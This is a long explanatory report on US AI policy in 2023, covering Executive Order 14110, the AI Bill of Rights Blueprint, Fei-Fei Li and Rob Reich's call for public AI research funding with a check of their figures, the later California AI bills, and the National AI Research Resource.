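# The Biden administration's 2023 AI policy and the case for responsible American leadership

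## American AI policy up to 2023 and the main actions of that year

In 2023 the administration of President Joe Biden turned artificial intelligence (AI) from a specialist subject of federal policy into a White House priority. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies in May, Biden met researchers and critics of the industry in June, and seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July. On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest federal action on AI up to then. These measures shared an idea of responsible leadership, in which a country leads in AI through its safeguards as well as its technology, and the two support each other. Biden gave the plainest official statement of this idea in the October order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).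 He wrote that American leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also means "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly".

Much of the Biden administration's 2023 AI policy had earlier origins. Biden inherited the language of American leadership from Donald Trump's first administration and an AI statute from the Congress of 2020. His staff had started working on algorithmic discrimination before ChatGPT's release. He relied heavily on executive orders, whose limits shaped what he could ask for and how long it would last.

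### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) traces the practice back to George Washington in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service. An order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power he already holds, either from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress by delegation. Justice Hugo Black stated that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* still uses Black's statement as its starting point.

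A president can therefore do much more about AI inside the government than outside it. He can tell the Commerce Department to write testing guidelines, or tell every department how to buy software. He cannot appropriate money or set up a licensing authority with new penalties, and he cannot place a duty on a private company unless an existing statute lets him. Trump's 2019 order on AI and Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity end with nearly identical paragraphs on these limits. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with whatever money Congress has provided, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by a federal agency's algorithm would have to sue under some other law.

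Executive orders are also "impermanent, absent action by Congress," as Richards puts it. A later president can revoke one with a signature unless Congress has written its provisions into statute. Congress never did that for Order 14110, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

### "American leadership" before Biden

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019, Federal Register), on February 11, 2019. He declared the United States the world leader in AI research and deployment, and called continued leadership "of paramount importance" to its economy and security. The White House sounded more anxious in its announcement, writing, "We cannot sit idly by and presume that our leadership is guaranteed," according to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site.

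Trump's 2019 order created an American AI Initiative with five principles. Four called for technological breakthroughs; technical standards and fewer barriers to testing and deployment; a trained workforce; and foreign markets open to American AI, with critical technology kept from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The other was that the country must foster trust in AI and "protect civil liberties, privacy, and American values" to realize the technology's full potential. People who distrust a technology hold back from using it, so protecting their liberties helps it spread. This is half of the case for responsible leadership, made four years before Biden's order. Trump did not make the other half of the case, that safeguards are part of what it means to lead.

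In practice he asked agencies for fairly modest things. They had to treat AI as a research priority and budget an "appropriate" but unspecified amount for it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, had 180 days to advise them on regulating AI applications, including how to lower barriers to their use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had the same time to plan for standards that would make AI reliable and trustworthy. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) compared several countries' policies that June in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*. They judged that the United States had until then been less active on AI ethics than China or the European Union, and read the order as a series of directions to agencies without detailed,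 binding ethical principles.

A Democratic House and a Republican Senate then put the same two aims into law in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act's first purpose, in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research. Its second is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The Act passed as part of the annual defense bill, which Trump vetoed. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate, on New Year's Day 2021, by 81 to 13, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). These votes are weaker evidence of support for the two aims than the Act's wording, because members were voting on a $740 billion defense bill and Trump's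 objections were not about AI.

The Act also gave the White House a coordinating office for AI and the president an advisory committee, which had to report on American competitiveness and on whether the government was dealing adequately with ethical, legal and safety issues. It required a strategic plan for federal AI research within two years and an update at least every three years. The Initiative expires on January 1, 2031, ten years after it began, but that is still much longer than an executive order can be relied on to last.

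The phrase "American leadership" remained in use after the Biden administration. In January 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (summarized by the Benton Institute), though its stated aim was "dominance".

### Rights and risks, October 2022 to February 2023

Biden's first major contribution to AI policy concerned the rights of people subject to automated decisions. On October 4, 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who helped lead the office, introduced it by describing parents whom police had arrested and jailed after facial recognition software misidentified them, and patients who could not get a life-saving organ transplant because of a biased algorithm (Nelson, 2022, *Remarks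 of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*).

The Blueprint is a set of requests to anyone who designs, develops or deploys automated systems, in business or in government. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities (a job, a loan, a school place) or their access to critical services such as healthcare. The office set out five protections:

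- Systems should be safe and effective. Developers should test them before release and monitor them afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy a system at all.
- Algorithms should not discriminate. Developers should look for disparities between groups before and after release, and should guard against data that stand in for race or sex.
- People should have control over data about them, and developers should collect only what a system strictly needs.
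- People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- People should be able to opt out in favor of a human where that is appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix mistakes.

The disclaimer in *About This Document*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the Blueprint as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It also allows for exceptions, since the police, for instance, might have good reason not to tell people about a system. The office pointed to existing policies that federal agencies did have to follow, including an order on trustworthy AI that Trump had signed in December 2020.

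NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. The framework gives organizations a voluntary method for meeting the public expectations described in the Blueprint. Congress had called for it in the 2020 Act, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST spent 18 months on it and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. The law firm Jones Day describes the framework's four functions in *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). "Govern" means putting people, processes and a culture in place to take risk seriously. "Map" means identifying a system's risks and what contributes to them, "measure" means assessing and monitoring those risks, and "manage" means continuing to allocate resources to them. A bank that scores loan applications with a model might make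 one executive answerable for it, work out who could lose from its errors, compare error rates between groups of applicants, and then retrain or withdraw the model if the gap is too wide.

Executive Order 14091 of February 16, 2023 bound agencies, but its subject was racial equity and only a few lines dealt with AI. In the White House's *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), Biden instructed agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity". He defined algorithmic discrimination as automated systems contributing to unjustified different treatment, or unjustified effects, that disfavor people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Agencies had to "consider opportunities" to consult their civil rights offices about AI and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, and Biden only "strongly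 encouraged" independent agencies to comply. These terms are softer than the White House's later summary of the order as a direction to "root out bias" in AI.

### ChatGPT and the meetings of May 2023

The framework had been in preparation since 2021, and the Blueprint came out eight weeks before the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials had written both with systems in mind that do a single job, such as ranking job applicants or matching faces. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a model that developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. The same model can draft a letter, write software, tutor a child or help a fraudster write an email.

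Foundation models complicated the approach of the previous autumn. A hospital can test a transplant algorithm for the one decision it supports, but the developer of a foundation model cannot foresee every use. A flaw in the model can also carry over into the products that other companies build on it. Only a few companies could afford to train the most capable models, so the White House had few developers to contact.

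ChatGPT gained millions of users so quickly that it caught European lawmakers off guard while they were drafting their AI Act, according to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*. Its rapid adoption also reminded officials in Washington of social media. Congress had let social media grow for years with little regulation, and many officials did not want to repeat the mistake, CNBC reported in a piece that the administration reprinted in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023). Biden said social media had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards in place". Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates consumer protection and competition, called for AI regulation on May 3, 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. By June,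 the White House chief of staff's office was holding several meetings a week on AI.

The day after Khan's call, Harris met with Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The White House (2023) attendance list also includes the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's chief advisers on economic and domestic policy, which suggests that the administration now saw AI as an issue for many areas of policy. Biden stopped by and told the executives that their work "has enormous potential—and enormous danger", according to WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023).

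The talks covered openness about how AI systems work, ways to check that they are safe and effective, and their security against attackers. Officials also pressed the companies to follow the Blueprint and the NIST framework, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). Both documents were voluntary, but the companies' chief executives had now heard from the vice president that they should not ignore the Blueprint.

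The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) set out three measures. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, bringing the total to 25 in a program that Congress had written into the 2020 Act. The new institutes would work on fields such as climate, agriculture, public health and cybersecurity. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to let thousands of outsiders test their models for faults at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in August. OMB promised to release draft rules that summer for the government's own use of AI.

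The White House justified both the funding and the warnings by arguing, in the same announcement, that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks". This went further than Trump's 2019 policy, which listed protecting liberties as one of five principles and gave none of them priority. It is also a causal claim, and the administration offered no evidence for it on May 4.

On May 23 the White House released a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, the first update since 2019. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), describes the plan as a roadmap for federal research investment. Congress had asked for a strategic plan by January of that year, so the administration was meeting an overdue legal duty as much as responding to ChatGPT. The pace then picked up, and CSET's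 *Summer of AI Action*, a chronology by a Georgetown University research center, lists multiple White House actions on AI between May and August. When leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on July 21, the administration said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was already drafting an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

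### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed that order on October 30, 2023. He organized it around eight principles: making AI safe and secure; promoting responsible innovation, competition and collaboration; supporting workers; advancing equity and civil rights; protecting consumers; protecting privacy and civil liberties; managing the risks of the government's own AI; and leading abroad, in safeguards as well as technology. The order gave more than 50 federal entities over 100 tasks, by the count of Chun and colleagues, most of them with deadlines. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. A few provisions applied to private companies, chiefly a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department. The definition of "agency" in the Federal Register text excludes the independent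 regulatory agencies, which Congress has given some independence from the president. These include the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. Both had pledged in April to use their existing powers against harms from AI, and Biden encouraged them to keep that pledge but gave them no deadline.

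## What Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich asked President Biden for

Four months before he signed the October order, President Biden met in San Francisco with eight people who had strong views on AI, none of whom ran the companies building the largest models. Among them were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher, who both taught at Stanford University. Li and Reich told him that America should lead responsibly in AI, and that this required far more public money for research. Ten days later they published the request as a short article.

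### The meeting at the Fairmont hotel

The other guests at the Fairmont on June 20, 2023, were Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful algorithms; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media; Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI; Sal Khan of the teaching site Khan Academy; and Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the White House science director, Arati Prabhakar, also attended. A White House official told MeriTalk that some guests had been outspoken about jobs, children, bias and unregulated AI, while others understood what AI could do for education and medicine "if this technology is built safely from the start".

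Reporters were in the room for about five minutes, according to a pool report kept by the American Presidency Project (2023). In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty. He committed his administration to "making sure AI systems are safe before they are released", though no general federal law required developers to show that their systems were safe. He asked Congress for a privacy law that would limit the collection of personal data and ban advertising aimed at children, and said that Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups in July. He told the reporters that he had "a lot to learn" before asking them to leave.

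Newspapers presented the guests as opponents of the industry. The Washington Post's headline was "Biden meets with tech company critics on AI", according to a digest of coverage that the White House sent out the next day. *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’ but comes with risks*, in the Los Angeles Times, listed Li among "some of Big Tech's loudest critics". That description fit Harris, Steyer and Buolamwini, but it fit Li poorly, since she had led AI work at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board, as the same article noted. She was also Scientific Partner at Radical Ventures, a venture capital fund with stakes in AI companies such as Cohere, and she wrote up the meeting for the fund's website.

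Biden had spent the previous day raising money in Silicon Valley. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, co-hosted one of the two fundraisers. The Los Angeles Times interpreted the visit as an attempt to engage both the industry donors Biden met on Monday and the people he met on Tuesday, who worried about the industry.

### What the other guests wanted

Two days later, in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), Harris said the guests had discussed problems more than remedies. He had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy", and cited a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of the Pentagon after a bombing. He favored making companies liable for the harm that follows from releasing a large model, a remedy that had come up in his other talks with officials. Without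 liability, he thought, commercial incentives to release quickly would override any talk of ethics. He also wanted an international agreement, and compared the task to the diplomacy that had limited nuclear weapons to nine countries.

Buolamwini was concerned with systems already in use. She spoke to Biden about facial recognition and other biometrics in policing, education and health care, according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*. In a later interview about her book, she too spoke of leadership, challenging Biden to have the United States lead on what she called "biometric rights", WFDD reported. She meant people's control over their own face and voice, which a fraudster can clone to fake a relative's call for help.

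Steyer told the president that young people could be the big winners or losers from AI, and that the technology might worsen their mental health. Etzioni told GeekWire that they had discussed a flood of election misinformation, which could tip a close race before anyone stopped it. He found Biden passionate about what AI might do for cancer research.

Several attendees used the word "moonshot" after the meeting, but they meant different things by it. Li and Reich meant public spending, while Etzioni meant bold research projects of the kind Americans love. Steyer attributed the word to "a couple of people" in the room, then said that a handful of large companies should not drive the future of AI. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in its headline that California leaders were asking Biden for a moonshot moment "to regulate AI".

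### The article of June 30

In *Stanford HAI Faculty Urge President Biden to Approach AI with a Moonshot Mentality* (published by Stanford HAI, 2023), Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich argued that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA and adopt "a mindset toward making sure America leads". Li was co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and Reich was an associate director. They thought the country could achieve the medical and scientific advances they hoped for, for example in cancer, only through heavy investment, "balanced by responsible stewardship of AI's integration into society".

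Li and Reich argued that big companies dominated AI and left government and universities as "supporting players". They asked Biden to give more scientists the means to do AI research. They named the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give US researchers publicly funded computing power, data and models, and complained that Britain's equivalent proposal was five times as large. In *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden’s AI Meeting*, her post for Radical Ventures, Li also asked for national laboratories modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics.

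Li and Reich expected the same computing power to ease the government's shortage of AI staff. They wrote that new PhDs mostly went to companies, largely for the resources and the pay. This argument is weaker than the previous one, because public computing might keep researchers at universities but wouldn't close the pay gap or bring them into government.

Li and Reich turned to regulation last, calling deepfakes a very real near-term threat and "careful regulation" crucial. They then warned that stifling innovation could let "another world power without America's resources and moral compass" take the lead, and could deprive people of life-saving discoveries within their lifetimes. They closed by warning that neglecting public research would have long-term consequences for democracy.

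The White House had said in May that the country must first mitigate AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities. Li and Reich, by contrast, treated regulation as necessary but also as a possible brake, and they never claimed that safeguards would help America lead. They argued instead that if America leads, its values will shape the technology. Much of their argument therefore rests on the premise of a "moral compass", for which they offered no evidence.

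Li explained what she had in mind in a 2021 article for The Hill, *America’s global leadership in human-centered AI can’t come from industry alone*, written when she joined the federal task force that designed the NAIRR. She wrote that other states were building technology to watch and censor their citizens, and warned of "a grim digital authoritarianism". She argued that American inventions rooted in human rights could instead spread freedom and prosperity. She added that AI was as good or as bad as the people who made and used it, which would apply to Americans as well.

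### Checking the figures

Li and Reich took their numbers from the AI Index, an annual statistical survey published by their institute. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) supports the numbers, but not all of their descriptions.

| Li and Reich's article | The 2023 AI Index |
|---|---|
| 32 "significant breakthroughs" from industry in 2022 and three from academia | 32 and three "significant machine learning systems", counted worldwide |
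| None from government | No separate category for government |
| 65% of AI PhDs enter industry | 65.4% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2021 |
| Less than 1% enter government | 0.7% of the same group |

The important mistake is the word "breakthroughs", because the Index counted significant machine learning systems, which are trained programs such as language models and image generators. In her Radical Ventures post, Li used the Index's sense and wrote of "significant industry-produced machine learning models". The Index team used a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which adds a system if, for example, it set a new performance record, attracted many citations or had historical importance. Epoch listed 38 systems for 2022, 23 of them language systems. A mathematician who explains why a training method works, or a sociologist who shows that a hiring model discriminates, may have made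 a breakthrough without releasing a system that Epoch could list.

Publication counts show the opposite. Stanford HAI found that universities and other educational institutions produced 75% of the world's AI publications in 2021, companies 7%, and governments just under 4%. Counting papers is also a flawed measure, since it gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. But the figures show that academic science was far from stopping and that government researchers had produced some work, though a reader of the June 30 article might well have concluded otherwise on both points.

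The accurate wording would have supported Li and Reich's proposal better. If universities had run out of ideas, more computing power would not obviously help them. The Index team gave a more practical reason for industry's dominance: state-of-the-art systems need large amounts of data, computing power and money. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, cost an estimated $8 million to train, about 160 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-2 did three years earlier. A shared public computing facility is a sensible answer to that problem.

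Epoch's list also tends to undercount recent academic work. The 2025 AI Index cautions that a university paper introducing an important design may take years to collect citations, a point the investment firm BOND repeats in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The gap between industry and academia also narrowed quickly. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 51 notable models from industry, 15 from academia and 21 from collaborations between the two, while the previous edition had found only one joint system. Some of that change may come from freely downloadable models that academics could build on, and some from how Epoch chose its entries. Whatever the cause, the "32 to three" figure came from an unusually lopsided year.

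The count is a poor guide to national leadership too. Sixteen of the 38 systems had at least one researcher from an American institution, compared with eight for Britain and three for China. By the measure Li and Reich chose, America was comfortably ahead in the year its companies most outproduced its universities. In her article for The Hill, Li made a longer-term argument that companies depend on basic research that universities do first, and that without federal money the supply of new ideas "will quickly run dry". She may be right, but a single year's count of finished systems cannot test that claim.

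The employment figures come from a survey of North American computer science departments and cover the first jobs of new PhD graduates. In 2011, industry and academia each hired about 41% of them. By 2021, academia's share had fallen to 28%, Stanford HAI found. The government's 0.7% is about two people out of roughly 300, so one more recruit would have raised the share by half. But the share had stayed near that level for five years, so the shortage is real.

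The survey recorded where graduates went but not why, so Li and Reich supplied the explanation about resources and salaries themselves. They leave out at least one other cause. Most US federal jobs are open only to citizens, but international students earned 69% of new computer science PhDs in North America in 2021.

### Li's and Reich's separate concerns

Li is a scientist who created ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures that helped to start the current era of AI, and she had spent years working on the use of cameras and sensors in hospitals. Earlier in 2023 she had shown the president's science advisers a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, that follow much the same course as the June article. They present AI both as a tool that can extend human abilities, for instance by watching over frail people at home, and as a source of harm. One slide illustrates the harm with the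 faces an image generator produced for "Assertive, CEO". The four policy slides cover industry's dominance, the steep rise in demand for computing, the NAIRR, and a "healthy AI ecosystem" of government, academia and industry, but none proposes a rule for companies.

She explained that choice to Issues in Science and Technology in the spring of 2024. "By policy I don't mean regulation exclusively," she said in *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024). Public money could also shape the field by paying for discoveries, students, and evaluation that people could trust. She used ibuprofen as a comparison. Few people know how it works, but they take it because public and private bodies have studied it and set standards for its use. Her own institute was evaluating and comparing language models but lacked the resources to do it well. This adds a safety argument for public computing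 that the June article had left out, since a university that cannot afford to run a large model cannot check a company's claims about it.

In March 2024 Li attended Biden's State of the Union address. The next day she told KTTZ (2024) that at the June meeting they had discussed a moonshot mentality "to invest in public sector AI to ensure America's leadership", and that much of this was about making AI a public good.

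Reich started from the education of engineers. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he recalled noticing that students arrived at Stanford already set on studying computer science, then went to work at technology companies without thinking much about policy. With the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and fellow political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, he started a course on ethics, policy and technological change, which the three turned into a book, *System Error* (2021). They criticize engineers for optimizing whatever is easy to measure, and argue that citizens should settle the resulting conflicts of values through democratic institutions. The June article's complaint about industry dominance fits both authors, but for different reasons. Li worried that scientists outside the companies could not do their work, while Reich worried that a few companies were making decisions that belonged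 to the public.

### Li against California's SB 1047

Li, who had called for careful regulation, opposed a California AI bill in an opinion article for Fortune on August 6, 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to take steps against any risks they found.

Li objected that the California bill would hold developers responsible when other people misused their models, and that it required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, she thought both would stifle AI development and that the bill did nothing about existing problems. She was especially concerned about open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and about smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants", as Fortune (2024)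 quoted her. She said she was not against AI governance. In the full text, published by Fortune China (2024), she calls legislation vital to safe AI development and offers to work with Wiener on a better bill.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that developers would need reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, but would not have to foresee every use of a model. Companies, he wrote, had already promised the White House much of what the bill required. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" in Fortune (2024) and expected it to encourage safety research.

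Li's critics had the stronger argument about the kill switch. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and that the bill set a separate threshold of $10 million for those who adapted someone else's model. The shutdown rule would therefore not have covered a copy on a stranger's computer. Li's point about liability is harder to dismiss, because a company that might be sued over what strangers do with its model has a reason to keep the model closed, and academics without large budgets depend on open ones.

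Her article influenced the debate over the bill. Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Their letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Fortune (2024) reported that he found it too broad and wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings instead, and that he asked a group of experts led by Li to propose guardrails for a future law.

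By then Li had her own company, World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space and had raised $230 million. One of its backers was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. Lovely complained that neither Fortune, when it published Li's article, nor the politicians who quoted her had mentioned the company. They should have, because readers were taking her word as an independent academic's. The bill's direct cost to World Labs was probably small, though, because the company would have had to spend over two-fifths of the money it had raised on training one model to reach the $100 million threshold. Li had also warned against stifling innovation in June 2023, when her known commercial tie was to Radical Ventures. Her interests are a reason to check her arguments closely, but they do not show that she changed her mind to suit them.

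### The California report on frontier AI

Li led Newsom's group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. In February 2025, while the group was working, Li wrote that AI policy should be based on science, not science fiction, a common complaint about people who warn of catastrophe. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group's final text, came out in June 2025 and was more sympathetic to such warnings than her remark would suggest. The co-leads wrote that they were unsure whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing would be very serious. They also wrote that lawmakers should not wait for a harm to happen before preparing for it.

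They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They said companies should publish more about how they test their models and guard against misuse. Outsiders should be able to examine the models without fear of being sued, employees who report dangers should be protected, and developers should tell the government about serious incidents. The report endorsed no particular bill, and it left out the parts of SB 1047 that Li had disliked most, the kill switch and the new liability for misuse.

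Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, that drew on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Since January 1, 2026, the largest developers have had to publish their safety plans for advanced models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Li had told Wiener in 2024 that she wanted to help write a better law, and her work on the report came close to that. Her position had also changed somewhat. In June 2023 she and Reich named deepfakes as a threat but gave no example of a careful regulation. Two years later she put her name to a list of duties for the developers of the most powerful models, justified partly by remote but severe dangers. Li also now writes about AI rules as the head of a company that sells AI, because World Labs released its first commercial product, the scene generator Marble, in November 2025.

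### Reich inside the government

In April 2024 Reich himself joined the government as senior advisor to the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had set up the institute at NIST after the October order, to test advanced models. His job was to bring in the views of civil society organizations, according to NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024). He stayed until January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. Stanford lent him to the government during his sabbatical, an unusual way to address the staffing problem he and Li had described. Reich joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". When a colleague thanked the team for turning down industry salaries, he objected that nobody should treat working for a democratic government on the century's most consequential technology as a sacrifice.

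The institute was a small version of the public evaluator Li had asked for that spring, but it had no power to regulate. Reich hoped it would make testing more scientific. He was scornful about red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm, because he said each company invented its own version and then put it on its website as proof of responsibility. He thought the whole AI field was professionally immature and contrasted it with gene editing. Soon after her discovery of CRISPR, he said, Doudna, who had sat at the same table in San Francisco, called leading colleagues together, and they published a call for a voluntary ban on its use in human embryos. When a Chinese scientist went ahead anyway, conferences and journals excluded him. Reich said he had yet to hear of an AI developer whose career had suffered for breaking a norm without breaking the law.

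Reich also raised a problem that the moonshot article does not. He estimated that fewer than a tenth of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, mentioned safety or security in their abstracts, and he called that a terrible allocation of talent. If he is right, giving academics more computing power would mostly produce more powerful AI, unless the funding came with conditions or the profession changed what it rewards. He urged young researchers to run for the boards of such conferences and change them from within.

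He also gave a different history of the technology, telling Stanford Impact Labs in a 2024 interview about his appointment that AI might be the first frontier technology in US history to develop "entirely outside the purview of government". That is roughly true of the largest commercial models, but not of the research behind them. Federal agencies supplied about three-quarters of the outside funding of American computer science departments in 2021, according to survey figures in Stanford HAI's 2023 report. Li's warning about the supply of new ideas makes sense only because the government has paid for so much of the science.

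In the same interview, Reich raised the central problem of responsible leadership, which is whether insisting on safety comes at the expense of innovation or creates the trust that companies need to keep innovating. He did not answer the question, but suggested that philosophers could help people think it through. The June 2023 article's warning about stifling innovation was closer to the first view.

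By March 2025 Reich was recommending patience with new laws. He told an audience of safety researchers that it was "a feature, not a bug of democracy that it lags behind the frontier", because early rules tend to fit a technology badly. But he expected a disaster to force lawmakers to act eventually, and wanted experts to have strict rules drafted by then. Li's California group had reached a more cautious position through different reasoning, and asked for disclosure now so that the state would learn of dangers early.

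China was the subject on which Reich had moved furthest from the 2023 article. The AI Safety Institute had helped launch an international network of similar bodies in November 2024, without China. Reich saw good arguments both for a group of democracies committed to human rights and for a scientific network open to any government that wished to join. He preferred public institutions somewhat insulated from geopolitics, where experts could share tests for dangers that threaten every country. He did not call for China's admission, but he said Americans should keep talking with Chinese scientists about safety. In 2023, he and Li had written of China only as a country that might take the lead in AI.

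## The National AI Research Resource and public computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was the only program Li and Reich named in their article, and Li had helped write its plan. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended that the United States spend $2.6 billion over six years on computing power, data and training for researchers outside the large companies. Congress has never passed a law establishing the program. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it at a small fraction of the planned size, using existing computers and donations from industry.

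### What universities could not afford

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) cites published cost estimates ranging from about $50,000 for a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

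The task force also estimated what ordinary researchers needed. Based on one agency's computing programs between 2016 and 2021, it calculated about $53 million for every 1,000 users, or $53,000 each over six years. The full $53,000 would have paid for one training run of the smallest of those models, and GPT-3 was about 1,600 times as large.

The day after Biden signed the October order, Li told an audience at Stanford that she knew of no university in the country, and possibly in the world, with more than 1,000 GPUs. She said training ChatGPT took tens of thousands, according to Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023). Her figure fits the university machines that later joined the program. CSET counted just over 800 GPUs in Delta, at the University of Illinois, and 360 in Frontera, at the University of Texas.

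Li also described a more ordinary shortage. Her team was recording intensive care patients with privacy-protected cameras, ran out of storage, and had to delete stretches of video in which patients had left the room. A fairly modest public facility, too small to train a model like ChatGPT, could have solved that problem.

### The task force and its plan

Stanford HAI had campaigned for a shared national facility for years. Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman who co-sponsored the bill to create one, credited the institute with the early vision. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to convene a task force to study whether and how to build the NAIRR. Its 12 members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organizations, started work in June 2021. They included Li; Oren Etzioni, who would sit with her at the Fairmont hotel two years later; and Andrew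 Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business.

Of the $2.6 billion in the task force's final report, $2.25 billion was for computers, data and software. The task force wanted $750 million of new resources every two years because AI hardware ages quickly. Running the program would cost about $60 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million.

One federal agency would house the program, and a committee of agency leaders would set its direction. An independent organization outside government would run it day to day, with advice from boards on science, technology and ethics and from a committee of users. This organization would connect researchers through a single website to supercomputers at universities and national laboratories and to commercial cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. It would not own most of these machines.

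Researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits and federal agencies could apply to use the resource, as could small businesses with certain federal research grants. Other companies would get only limited access, for research in the public interest. A teacher who wanted about $1,000 of computing for a class would fill in a simple form and hear back within two weeks. Expert panels would meet every quarter to review larger research projects.

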